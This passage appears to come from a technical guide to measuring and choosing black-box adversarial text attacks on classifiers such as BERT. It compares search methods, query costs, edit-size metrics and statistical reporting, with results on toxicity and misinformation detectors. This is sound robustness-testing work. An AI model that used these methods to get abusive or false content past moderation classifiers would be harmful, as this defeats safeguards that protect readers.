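| Character edit distance | Insertions, deletions and substitutions of characters | "Happy" is only 2 edits from "unhappy", but "film" is 6 from "picture" |
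| Sentence-embedding similarity | Closeness of overall meaning | One reversed word may barely affect the score of a long text |
| BERTScore | Closeness of meaning, token by token | Unchanged tokens dominate the average |
| Change in perplexity | Loss of fluency | "A bad film" is as fluent as "a good film" |

An attack can change a smaller percentage of the words in long texts than in short ones, yet change more words per text. Against BERT, TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words in short film reviews and 6.1% in long ones. At the average lengths of 20 and 215 words, that is about three words in a short review and 13 in a long one.

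Character edit distance suits attacks that use misspellings, but papers scale it differently. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which tests language models that review scientific papers, reports a character-level modification rate of over 130% for an attack that rewrites whole sentences. A rate can exceed 100% if the distance is divided by the original text's length and the rewritten text is longer. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion divide by the length of the longer text, which keeps the result between 0 and 1.

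A report should state the formula behind a sentence-embedding score, because the score depends on the formula as well as the encoder. Jin and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.65 for short film reviews and describe it as a cosine, which would mean an angle of 49 degrees between the embeddings of the original and altered text. If the figure came from the formula in their released code, which subtracts the angle in radians from 1, the angle would be 20 degrees.

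BERTScore uses context-dependent vectors to match each token with the most similar token in the other text, then averages the similarities. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, TextFooler and BERT-Attack modified about 7% to 14% of the text, yet BERTScore stayed above 0.98. Even the sentence rewrites scored 0.86. Small differences in BERTScore can therefore be important.

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For n tokens, it is

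exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) )

An unusual word has a low probability, so it raises the text's perplexity. Yoo and colleagues measured this change with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. On the same film reviews, with replacements from HowNet, perplexity rose by 37% under full greedy search and by 70% when the attack replaced words in random order.

Language models can also score similarity directly, but they too make mistakes. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3-70B as a judge and found that it gave high scores to many edited messages that kept only fragments of the original.

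#### What a second measure adds

Jin and colleagues compared sentence similarity with the percentage of words changed. A linear regression gave an r-squared of 0.94 for text classification and 0.97 for entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). A straight line therefore accounts for at least 94% of the variation in each task, so similarity seems to add little once we know the percentage of words changed.

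That conclusion probably holds only for averages. A regression on the 15 pairs of averages that Jin and colleagues published for classification gives an r-squared of about 0.92, close to their own figure, so they probably used averages. Individual texts could vary much more. All the results also came from one attack with one source of replacements, so the quality of a typical replacement changed little.

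When the quality does change, the two measures can disagree. When Jin and colleagues removed TextFooler's similarity check, the share of words changed in short film reviews improved from 16.7% to 14.8%, but similarity worsened from 0.65 to 0.58. The attack needed fewer edits because each one could change the meaning more. A similarity score is therefore most useful for comparing attacks with different constraints or sources of replacements.

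The similarity score is less useful for very short texts. Jin and colleagues found that the scores became more stable above ten words, and they analysed entailment separately because sentences in that task average only 8 to 11 words. Removing the similarity check lowered the score on SNLI by 0.01, and they attributed this small drop to the encoder being less sensitive on texts under 20 tokens. For such texts, it is better to report the number of changed words and have people read a sample.

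### Why weak attacks can look gentle

Papers usually average the size of edits over successful attacks only. A weak attack succeeds mainly on easy inputs, which need few edits, while a stronger one also succeeds on hard inputs, which need more. This survivor effect can make the weaker attack look gentler even if it makes larger edits on every input that both attacks break. In this invented example, each attack runs on 50 easy and 50 hard inputs:

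| | Easy inputs broken | Words changed | Hard inputs broken | Words changed | Average over all successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attack | 50 | 5% | 40 | 20% | 11.7% |
| Weak attack | 50 | 8% | 0 | – | 8.0% |

The effect also appears when the same attack gets a larger query budget. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, ran TextFooler against a BERT news classifier with three budgets:

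| Query budget | Success rate | Average share of words changed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.1% | 6.3% |
| 200 | 36.2% | 10.2% |
| 300 | 55.9% | 14.4% |

TextFooler stops at its first success, so a larger query budget should leave earlier successes unchanged. On that assumption, the inputs it broke only with the second hundred queries needed changes to about 13% of their words, and those that took the third hundred needed 22%. The percentage rose because the larger budget let the attack reach harder inputs, not because it made the attack cruder.

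Yoo and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing edit quality only on inputs that every search method had broken. In the invented example, these are the 50 easy inputs, where the strong attack changes 5% of the words and the weak one 8%. But this shared set can be no larger than the set of inputs the weakest attack breaks. When Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on film reviews with embedding synonyms, the least successful search broke 17.0% of inputs, so the comparison could cover at most that share. Guo and colleagues instead excluded attacks with much lower success rates from their quality comparison, which reduces the survivor effect but doesn't remove it.

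Another remedy keeps every input, including the failures, by plotting the success rate against a cap on edits. If every input in the invented example needs exactly the average number of edits for its group, the curves pass through these points:

| Maximum share of words changed | Strong attack | Weak attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 0% |
| 8% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 90% | 50% |

The strong attack is at least as good at every cap. One run of ranked greedy search is enough to draw the curve, since a cap would only stop the same search earlier. Other methods might search differently under different caps, so they need a separate run for each point.

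### Counting queries

The average number of queries also depends on which attacks are counted. Yoo and colleagues average over successful attacks, while BODEGA averages over all inputs. Failed attacks often use the most queries, because the search goes through every word before stopping.

Suppose an attack on 100 reviews succeeds on 20, using 30 queries each, and fails on 80, using 220 each. It uses 18,200 queries in total, which we can report in three ways:

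- 30 queries per success
- 182 queries per attempt
- 910 queries for each adversarial example found

The first figure is useful for comparing attacks on inputs that all of them break. Testers can use the second to plan how much computation they need, and the third measures all the computation needed to collect adversarial examples, for instance as training data. *RL-ATTACK* defines its count as the average number of queries "to create a single adversarial example", which could mean either the first or the third. It also excludes the queries used to train the attacker, on the grounds that they go to cheap offline models.

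As with edits, we can plot the success rate against a limit on queries. Yoo and colleagues did this for limits of up to 20,000 queries per text on Yelp and 3,000 on the shorter texts. Unlike an average query count, these curves show whether an attack would still work against a service that restricts requests.

The number of queries to the victim model doesn't measure all the computation an attack needs. A sentence encoder may have to check hundreds of candidates, and some attacks use language models to write the edits. Dynamic Deceptor, an attack by Sultana and colleagues, makes at most eight rounds of revisions, so it sends the victim model few queries. But it uses several language models for each revision, and with GPT-4o the attack cost an average of $0.07 per input, while a simpler version cost $0.015.

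### Sampling error

A success rate from a sample of inputs is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a proportion p measured on n independent inputs as

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured success rate. The sample size is the number of inputs attacked, excluding those the model had already misclassified. For a success rate of 20% on 500 attacked inputs, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/500) = 1.8 percentage points, and the interval is 20% plus or minus 3.5 points. Halving that margin requires four times as many inputs.

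The formula fails if an attack never succeeds, since it then gives a margin of zero. In that case, the upper limit on the true success rate is roughly 3/n, so if an attack fails on all 50 inputs in a test, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

The margin is also too small if the inputs are related. BODEGA's propaganda task, for example, divides news articles into sentences, and an attack may have similar success on sentences from the same article. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for such groups. On one reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard errors were three times as large as the ordinary ones. If a tester attacks several versions of each message, the messages are the independent units.

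#### Comparing two attacks on the same inputs

Suppose that attack A breaks 120 of 500 inputs (24%) and attack B breaks 100 (20%). If the attacks ran on separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√( SE_A² + SE_B² ) = 2.6 points

The difference would be 4 points plus or minus 5.1, so it could easily be due to chance.

If both attacks ran on the same inputs, we can use a paired comparison, which depends only on the inputs where the results differ. Let b be the number that only A breaks and c the number that only B breaks. The difference in success rates is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

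√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

If both attacks succeed on 95 inputs, then b = 25 and c = 5. The standard error is 1.1 points and the difference is 4 points plus or minus 2.1, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Pairing narrows the margin when the attacks tend to succeed on the same inputs. If they succeeded independently, they would share only 24 successes, and the paired margin would be 5.1 points again. With less overlap, it would be wider. Different attacks' successes usually overlap because some texts are easier to attack than others, and Sultana and colleagues found that this overlap was substantial. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison in general.

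Comparing two models needs more care because they may misclassify different inputs before the attack. The tester can compare success rates on inputs that both models label correctly, or after-attack accuracy on the full sample. Neither comparison accounts for differences between training runs, and measuring those differences requires several trained copies of each model.

### Composite scores

A composite score combines success and similarity in one number. BODEGA's score for an edited text is

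BODEGA = confusion × semantic × character

Confusion is 1 if the prediction changes and 0 otherwise. The semantic score comes from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how close two sentences are in meaning. The character score is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer text. An edit that changes the prediction with a semantic score of 0.80 and a character score of 0.95 scores 1 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.

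Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion designed the score this way because they saw no good method for setting a minimum similarity that would work across tasks. The score rewards edits that stay closer to the original text instead of rejecting those below a threshold. The average covers all inputs and counts failures as 0, so a weak attack can't gain by succeeding only on easy inputs. But the survivor effect still applies to the average semantic and character scores that BODEGA also reports for successes alone.

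Two attacks can have nearly the same overall score but very different success rates and semantic scores. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest that ranked six teams by their average BODEGA score. Against a BERT detector of COVID-19 misinformation, the existing attack BERT-Attack scored 0.42 and the team SINAI scored 0.41. BERT-Attack succeeded on 74% of inputs with a semantic score of 0.60, while SINAI succeeded on 47% with a semantic score of 0.89.

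The semantic score can also be wrong. For the fact-checking task, annotators read 100 successful examples from each team and judged whether each preserved the original meaning. The last column below multiplies the success rate by the share that did, to estimate how often each attack succeeded without changing the meaning.

| Team | BODEGA score | Success rate | Meaning preserved | Success with meaning preserved |
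|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | 0.82 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| OpenFact | 0.80 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz | 0.71 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 0.66 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 0.51 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 0.44 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The two teams with the highest scores almost never preserved the original meaning. Fact-checking is especially hard because changing one year or name can make a true claim false, which is why the organisers chose it. SINAI replaced letters with lookalikes, which left the claims intact.

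A measure becomes less informative when an attack optimises it. *TextTrojaners at CheckThat! 2024* (Guzman Piedrahita, Fazla and Krauter, 2024) describes an attack that gathers several successful texts and returns the one with the highest BLEURT score, which is also part of the contest's score. Guo and colleagues' LBA, a label-only attack, searches for texts with few changed words, high similarity and good fluency. With 50 queries per film review, it changed 14.0% of the words, while the rival attack TextHoaxer changed 21.6%. But judging by GPT-4o's labels, which had no role in the search, the smaller edits barely improved the share of texts that kept their original label, which was 66.2% for LBA and 66.1% for TextHoaxer.

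The BODEGA score also does not account for the number of queries. On propaganda detection with a small recurrent network, TextTrojaners scored 0.70 with 593 queries per text, and TurQUaz scored 0.68 with 96. Composite scores can be convenient for ranking many attacks, but a report should always also give their components and the number of queries.

### What a report of an attack must state

The table lists the minimum that a reader needs to interpret a result or repeat the test, with invented entries as an example.

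| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Victim model | Review classifier, version 3.1, 90.0% accurate on the sample |
| Inputs | 1,000 random reviews, of which 900 attacked and 100 skipped as misclassified; no refusals |
| Goal | Untargeted; any wrong label counts |
| Permitted edits | 50 embedding neighbours per word; word cosine of at least 0.8; angular sentence similarity to the original of at least 0.84, with the encoder named |
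| Search | Ranked greedy search, words ranked by deletion, at most 500 queries per review |
| Success | 270 of 900, or 30.0% ± 3.0 points; after-attack accuracy 63.0% |
| Size of edits | 14% of words on average over the 270 successes; 12% success rate with at most two changed words |
| Cost | 60 queries per success, 150 per attempt |
| Validity | Readers gave the original label to 78 of 100 randomly chosen successes |

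## Choosing between greedy, beam and population search

Greedy search works on one text and never undoes an edit. Beam search and population searches keep several edited texts at once, so they can find combinations of edits that greedy search misses, but they need more queries. In published comparisons, the gain in success rate over ranked greedy search ranges from zero to almost 30 percentage points.

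### Beam search

Beam search tries every replacement at every position, as full greedy search does, but after each round it keeps the B highest-scoring texts instead of one, where B is the beam width. In the next round, it tries every permitted edit to each of these texts, pools the results and again keeps the best B.

A beam of width 2 needs fewer edits than full greedy search in the earlier example, where edits a, b and c lowered the correct label's probability by 0.30, 0.25 and 0.25 on their own. Full greedy search keeps only a after the first round and ends up making all three edits. The beam also keeps b or c, so in the second round it tries b and c together and flips the label with two edits. But a beam of width B still misses a pair of edits if neither ranks among the best B on its own.

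With W words and T replacements per word, the first round takes WT queries, and each later round takes up to B times as many as the same round of full greedy search. After k rounds the total is at most

T × [W + B × ((W − 1) + (W − 2) + … + (W − k + 1))]

The table assumes ten replacements per word.

| Text | Ranked greedy | Full greedy | Beam search, width 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words, success after 3 edits | 50 | 570 | 3,160 |
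| 200 words, success after 15 edits | 350 | 28,950 | 217,600 |

At a thousand predictions per second, the long text takes about 0.4 seconds with ranked greedy search, 29 seconds with full greedy search and 3.6 minutes with beam search. Storing earlier predictions saves some queries, because beam search can reach the same text by making the same edits in a different order.

### Genetic algorithms and particle swarms

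Yoo and colleagues ran the genetic algorithm by Alzantot and colleagues with a population of 60 texts for up to 20 generations. It works as follows:

1. Create each text by choosing a random word of the original and giving it the replacement with the highest score.
2. Stop if the highest-scoring text in the population flips the label.
3. Otherwise, copy that text into the next generation. Fill each of the other 59 places with a "child" of two texts, drawn so that higher scores are more likely. The child takes each word from one of its two parents at random.
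4. Give one random word in each child its best replacement, then return to step 2.

In population search, a child can combine edits that the search found separately. It can also lose an edit, because one parent may still have the original word, whereas greedy and beam search never restore a word. If each parent has one edit, at different positions, the child inherits both with probability 1/4 and neither with probability 1/4. The population can also keep edits that are too weak to stay in a beam, so the algorithm has some chance of finding two edits that work only together.

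Choosing words at random is less effective in long texts. If all words are equally likely to be chosen, 60 random choices have a 95% chance of including a given word in a 20-word text, but only a 26% chance in a 200-word text. Later generations add fewer than 1,200 changes.

Particle swarm optimisation, the search in the SememePSO attack, also used 60 texts and up to 20 rounds in these tests. For each text, the search scores every one-word change and samples one. It then mixes the text with the best version of that text so far and with the best text found by the whole swarm. Sampling lets the search take steps that don't look best at the time, and mixing spreads successful edits through the swarm. Because the search scores every change, one round on a 20-word text with ten replacements per word can take 60 × 200 = 12,000 queries.

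The original versions of both population search algorithms could combine two texts into one that broke the constraints. Yoo and colleagues added a check to prevent this, since the algorithms would otherwise have searched a larger space than the other methods. Both algorithms also make random choices, so a tester should run them several times, whereas greedy and beam search return the same result every time.

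### A benchmark with fixed search spaces

Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT and an LSTM on Yelp reviews and short film reviews, and BERT alone on SNLI sentence pairs. They used 1,000 texts each from Yelp and SNLI and 500 film reviews. For each of the five model-dataset pairs, they took replacement words from embeddings, HowNet and WordNet in turn, which gave 15 comparisons. Within each comparison, every search had the same replacements and constraints and unlimited queries.

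The table shows success rates against BERT, with average queries per successful attack in brackets. Ranked greedy search used the unknown-token ranking.

| Search | Film reviews, HowNet | Yelp, HowNet | Yelp, embeddings | SNLI, HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked greedy | 53.6% (58) | 92.3% (344) | 33.2% (187) | 85.1% (47) |
| Full greedy | 78.6% (214) | 93.2% (3,668) | 39.5% (810) | 87.3% (77) |
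| Beam, width 8 | 81.2% (632) | 95.6% (19,810) | 42.7% (5,546) | 89.4% (125) |
| Genetic algorithm | 80.0% (1,670) | 89.3% (11,015) | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.0% (477) |
| Particle swarm | 82.4% (2,039) | 96.6% (62,346) | 47.2% (20,279) | 89.1% (398) |

On film reviews with HowNet, swarm search beat ranked greedy search by 29 points, and full greedy search beat ranked greedy search by 25. Most of the benefit therefore came from trying every position, and keeping several texts added little. On Yelp with HowNet, ranked greedy search left little room for improvement. Beam search added 3.3 points but used 58 times as many queries, and swarm search added 4.3 points but used 181 times as many.

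A wide beam is rarely worth the extra computation. Doubling the width from 4 to 8 raised the success rate by 0.6 percentage points on both film reviews and Yelp with HowNet, which amounts to three more successful attacks on 500 film reviews.

Across all 15 comparisons, the swarm's success rate averaged 1.2 points higher than the width-8 beam's. It needed 6.3 times as many queries, excluding one extreme case. Almost all of its advantage came from Yelp, where the gap averaged 2.8 points. On film reviews and SNLI the gap averaged 0.1 points, so there's little reason to use a swarm on short texts.

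The genetic algorithm did worst for the number of queries it used. It beat the width-8 beam in only one of the 15 comparisons and used more queries in 11. On Yelp with HowNet, it succeeded less often than ranked greedy search while using 32 times as many queries. This may well be because it chooses words at random and Yelp reviews are long.

#### Size of the edits

The ranking changes if making fewer edits matters more than the success rate. On Yelp reviews that every search attacked successfully using embedding synonyms, the width-8 beam changed 3.2% of the words, full greedy search 3.4%, the genetic algorithm 5.1%, ranked greedy search 6.5% and the swarm 6.6%. In a 150-word review, that is about five words for the beam and ten for the swarm. The swarm has no step that specifically removes unnecessary edits, which probably explains why its texts contain so many.

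Fewer edits also left the text more fluent. Perplexity rose by 20% with beam search, 44% with ranked greedy search and 47% with swarm search. Full greedy search is the better trade-off here, because its edits were almost as small as those of beam search and it needed only about a seventh as many queries.

#### Limited queries

When Yoo and colleagues limited the number of queries per text, ranked greedy search had a relatively high success rate on Yelp and film reviews after few queries, but full greedy and beam search overtook it as the limit rose. The genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimization had lower success rates than the other methods. On SNLI, using queries to rank the words gave no advantage.

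At the smallest query limits, replacing words in random order did better than testing each word's importance first, because that testing uses queries.

### Comparisons under other constraints

Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for their genetic algorithm, which suggested that greedy search was better. But TextFooler accepted replacements with a word similarity of 0.5, while the genetic attack required 0.75. Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same constraints and ran them on 1,000 short film reviews against BERT:

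| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Ranked greedy | 91.1% | 77 | 18.9% |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 3,226 | 17.2% |
| TFAdjusted's (strict) | Ranked greedy | 10.6% | 27 | 11.1% |
| TFAdjusted's (strict) | Genetic | 12.0% | 4,432 | 11.0% |

Under equal constraints, the genetic algorithm was more successful than TextFooler, so TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from its looser constraints. The genetic algorithm needed 42 times as many queries as TextFooler under the loose constraints and 164 times as many under the strict ones. Its 1.4-point lead under the strict constraints may be due to chance.

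Even the lead of 3.9 points under loose constraints is smaller than the gap between two results for nominally the same attack. The same paper reports a success rate of 86.6% for TextFooler on short film reviews, 4.5 points below the figure in the table. A fair comparison of searches therefore needs the same software and the same inputs.

Bespalov and colleagues compared search methods on three toxicity detectors, using the same mixture of synonyms and character edits for every search. Average query counts are in brackets.

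| Detector | Ranked greedy | Beam | Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 99.3% (48) | 99.7% (659) | 92.7% (846) |
| Multi-label | 98.8% (49) | 99.5% (756) | 88.9% (877) |
| Offensive tweets, three labels | 72.2% (48) | 90.1% (442) | 80.5% (1,026) |

Compared with greedy search, beam search reduced the failure rate by just under two thirds on both the multi-label detector and tweets. On the multi-label detector, the rate fell from 1.25% to 0.46%, a drop of less than one point, with 15 times as many queries. On tweets, it fell from 27.8% to 9.9%, a drop of 18 points, with nine times as many queries. The drop in points was small on the multi-label detector because greedy search had left so few failures to eliminate.

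The genetic algorithm did worse than ranked greedy search on the binary and multi-label detectors. It may have used its edits on harmless words in comments where most of the abuse was in one or two words.

### What a better search gains

Berger and colleagues questioned whether these tests need a sophisticated search. They tried repeated random sampling, a much simpler method that goes through the words in random order, tries one randomly chosen replacement at each position and keeps it if the score rises. If the label hasn't changed by the end of a pass, the method starts another. Each attempt takes one query, whereas ranked greedy search tries every replacement for a word before choosing one.

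The next table shows the results of attacking BERT on short film reviews. The only constraint on replacements was that each had to be among the original word's 50 nearest embedding neighbours.

| Search | Success rate | Queries | Words changed | Changes in a 20-word review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated random sampling | 98.7% | 16 | 37.5% | 7.5 |
| Ranked greedy | 99.6% | 154 | 16.6% | 3.3 |
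| Full greedy | 100% | 1,112 | 9.2% | 1.8 |
| Beam, width 8 | 100% | 2,504 | 8.9% | 1.8 |
| Particle swarm | 100% | 4,010 | 10.5% | 2.1 |

Random sampling succeeded almost as often as the other methods, with a tenth as many queries as ranked greedy search. Although the sampling is random, the method used the score to decide which edits to keep. Unlike the other searches, it could also change the same word more than once.

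The better searches used more queries but made smaller edits. In a 20-word review, ranked greedy search changes about four fewer words than random sampling and uses 138 more queries. Full greedy search reduces the changes by another one and a half words and uses 958 more queries than ranked greedy search. Beam search more than doubles the queries of full greedy search but changes almost as many words. These averages are comparable because every method succeeded on nearly all the reviews.

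If a test counts only attacks that change at most 10% of the words, many of the successes from random sampling count as failures. Under this limit, a better search also improves the success rate.

Comparing these results with those of Yoo and colleagues shows when the choice of search method most affects the attack's success. All three rows are for BERT on short film reviews.

| Permitted replacements | Ranked greedy | Best other search |
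|---|---|---|
| Embedding neighbours, strict word and sentence limits | 17.8% | 21.8% |
| HowNet, strict sentence limit only | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Embedding neighbours, no limits | 99.6% | 100% |

Under strict limits, even an excellent search has few options, and repeated random sampling reached 17.3%, close to ranked greedy search. With no limits, almost any sequence of edits eventually flips the label. The choice of search method matters most between these extremes, where successful combinations exist but the attack can make only a few edits.

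Repeated random sampling is a useful check on claims about new attacks. If it comes close to a new attack's success rate in the same search space, that rate mainly reflects the permitted edits. The new search may still be valuable, but its developers would need to show that it makes smaller edits or gets better results under a query cap.

### Searching with labels alone

Most label-only attacks, like the one by Maheshwary and colleagues, begin with a heavily edited text that the model already mislabels, then try to shrink the edits. Queries near this text are more informative than queries near the original, where changing a word rarely affects the label. Changing a word in the mislabelled text often restores the correct label and so reveals which positions matter.

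*TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses this information to build a table of weights. The attack replaces words with random synonyms until the label changes. It then alters or restores up to five of the changed words at a time. If the label is still wrong, the attack keeps the new version and lowers the weights of the positions involved, because they probably matter little. If the correct label returns, it raises their weights. In later steps, the attack is more likely to alter positions with low weights. It also mixes pairs of successful texts, as a genetic algorithm does.

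Yu and colleagues compared TextHacker with two population searches that could see the model's probabilities. Each attack had 2,000 queries per text, and a success counted only if it changed less than 25% of the words. The success rates against BERT were:

| Search | Information used | Short film reviews | News | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | Probabilities | 65.6% | 40.5% | 50.9% |
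| Particle swarm | Probabilities | 74.4% | 45.8% | 60.3% |
| TextHacker | Labels only | 73.1% | 63.2% | 81.5% |

TextHacker did far better on the longer texts despite using only labels. A budget of 2,000 queries is small for a population search on a long review, so the comparison doesn't show that labels are as useful as probabilities. A greedy attack that used probabilities would have been a harder test.

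#### LBA and low query budgets

LBA, the 2026 attack by Guo and colleagues, tries to shrink the edits with far fewer queries. After the random start, it repeatedly picks one of the changed positions and proposes another synonym. Before querying the model, it estimates how promising the new text is:

value = aggressiveness × quality

Aggressiveness depends on how often the position has appeared among the changed words of successful texts. Quality is a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.50 for reducing the number of changed words, 0.25 for sentence similarity, 0.15 for grammar and 0.10 for fluency. (As printed, the fluency term rewards higher perplexity, so anyone reimplementing the attack should reverse its sign.)

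LBA then compares the proposal's value with that of the current text, adjusting for the change in similarity. A promising proposal is more likely to pass, but a random threshold sometimes admits a weaker one, which helps the search escape a dead end. LBA queries the classifier only for proposals that pass. Because the attack can return to the same position many times, it can revise an early choice that a greedy search would have kept.

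The table shows results for BERT on Yelp reviews. TextHoaxer is an older label-only attack with the same random start, and TextFooler uses probabilities.

| Query limit | TextFooler: success | TextFooler: words changed | Both label-only attacks: success | TextHoaxer: words changed | LBA: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32.2% | 7.7% | 97.1% | 17.2% | 8.2% |
| 400 | 63.0% | 8.0% | 99.4% | 13.7% | 7.3% |
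| 600 | 80.1% | 8.3% | 99.6% | 11.3% | 6.6% |

The label-only attacks have the same success rate because the random start alone determines whether they succeed. LBA's contribution is to change fewer words, less than half as many as TextHoaxer at 200 queries.

The comparison with TextFooler is less clear because TextFooler checks sentence similarity at every replacement, while the random start filters synonyms only by part of speech. Its looser rules may explain some of the difference in success.

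Limiting edits can greatly lower these success rates. Against BERT on short film reviews with 100 queries, TextHoaxer succeeded on 93.6% of inputs and changed 16.9% of the words in tests by Guo and colleagues. In *PivotAttack*'s tests, which limited the share of changed words, it succeeded on 37.0% and changed 4.9%. The two BERT models may differ, but the limit probably explains most of the gap. A high success rate for a label-only attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of the text it changed.

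#### Working outwards from the original

*PivotAttack* attacks sets of words that together support a prediction, and avoids starting from a heavily edited text. It tests a set by masking other words at random and checking whether the label stays the same. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" alone did not preserve the label reliably enough, but keeping "great" and "character" did.

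To use fewer queries, the attack treats the choice of set as a multi-armed bandit problem. It computes upper and lower confidence bounds for each candidate set and uses further queries where the bounds leave the best choice uncertain. With 100 queries and a limit on changed words, it succeeded on 47.5% of the short film reviews, the highest rate among eight label-only attacks. Its success rate on Yelp tied for the highest but was only 9.7%, because 100 queries are very few for reviews of that length.

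### Learned guides and chains of attacks

Bayesian optimisation goes further in directing queries by fitting a statistical model to the texts queried so far. The model predicts the scores of untried texts and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The attack then queries a text whose predicted score is high, or whose score could turn out much higher than predicted. *PivotAttack* cites a 2022 attack by Lee and colleagues as an example of Bayesian search on text. Fitting the model also takes computation, so this approach suits queries that take a lot of time or money.

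Language models can guide a search as well as propose replacements. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) describes VIWHard, a 2025 attack that learns from a substitute classifier which words are likely to matter. It ranks the words of a new text without querying the victim model, takes replacements from a masked language model and refines the result with a genetic algorithm. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) describes an attack that rewrites whole sentences using only label feedback.

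Different searches often succeed on different texts, so running several can be more productive than improving one. Chen and colleagues searched for the best chain of three attacks from a set of seven label-only attacks. Each attack in the chain starts from the original text and uses what remains of a shared budget of 1,000 queries. An attack counts as successful only if it changes at most 10% of the words and keeps a sentence similarity of at least 0.9.

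Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the chosen chain beat the best single attack by 0.3 to 15.8 points, with a median of about three. The evidence that the choice of chain matters is weaker. On one task, a chain of the three strongest attacks succeeded on 49.5% of inputs, although its first attack alone reached 55.8% on the same model and data. Later attacks in a chain can't undo the first one's successes, so the two figures probably come from different settings or runs.

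### A rule of choice

Text length should decide which search to try first, because it determines how quickly the amount of computation grows. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for a sentence or two and ranked greedy search for anything longer than a few sentences. The table extends their advice to other needs, assuming the constraints stay the same.

| Situation | Search to use |
|---|---|
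| One or two sentences, thousands of queries available | Beam search with a width of 4 |
| One or two sentences, a few hundred queries | Full greedy search if most words have few replacements, otherwise ranked greedy search |
| More than a few sentences | Ranked greedy search |
| Fewer queries than words | Random order, or a ranking that needs no queries to the victim model |
| Small edits matter, short text | Full greedy search |
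| Small edits matter, long text | Ranked greedy search, then a pass that restores unnecessary replacements |
| Long text, highest possible success, cost unimportant | Particle swarm and beam search, counting a success by either |
| Labels only | An attack that shrinks its edits, such as LBA, with a cap on changed words |

When a text is long and queries are limited, a tester can also look for influential words by testing groups of them. A binary search removes each half of the text in turn, then repeats this on the half that matters more. Finding one word among 200 this way takes about 16 queries instead of 200, but the search can miss a word whose effect depends on the other half. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) combines binary and greedy selection to balance the reduction in queries against the loss of effectiveness.

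A tester who doesn't have enough compute to run beam search on every input can run it on a random sample of the inputs where ranked greedy search failed. Suppose ranked greedy search breaks 700 of 1,000 messages, and beam search breaks 40 of 100 randomly chosen failures. Running both searches on all the messages would break an estimated 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 82% of them, with a margin of about three points because the sample is small. If beam search breaks none of the 100, ranked greedy search is probably thorough enough for that model and those constraints.

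## How results differ between tasks and between models

In 2019, Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT classifiers for seven English datasets. The scores are now dated, but the attack was the same each time, so they show how much a result depends on the task. IMDB contains long film reviews, AG News contains short news items on four topics, and SNLI and MultiNLI contain sentence pairs for entailment.

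| Data | Labels | Average words | Accuracy before attack | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 2 | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 2 | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News | 4 | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 2 | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
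| SNLI | 3 | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MultiNLI ("matched" part) | 3 | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

TextFooler overturned 80% of BERT's correct predictions on fake news and 96% on SNLI, the lowest and highest rates among the tasks. The share of words it changed varied far more across tasks, by a factor of 3.6, and the number of queries varied by a factor of 73. Text length explains most of the difference in queries, since every task took between five and just over eight queries per word.

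### Why some tasks take more edits

The two sets of film reviews show the effect of length most clearly, because they share a subject and a pair of labels. The attack changed a smaller share of the words in the long reviews but more words in total. A long review offers more words to choose from but also contains more evidence for the original label.

The attack changed about 21 words per review on Yelp, compared with 13 on IMDB. Yelp reviews are shorter, so length can't explain the difference. BERT was more accurate on Yelp, and Jin and colleagues observed that more accurate models were generally harder to attack. BERT may also have been more confident on Yelp, in which case each review would need more edits to flip the label.

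The results don't show that untargeted attacks get easier with more labels, although they should, because any wrong label counts as a success. Attacks on AG News, which has four labels, had to change the largest share of words. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) ran three attacks on undefended convolutional networks. After the attacks, the networks still correctly labelled 0.6% to 2.6% of the inputs they had originally labelled correctly on IMDB, which has two labels, and 4.9% to 7.2% on Yahoo Answers, which has ten.

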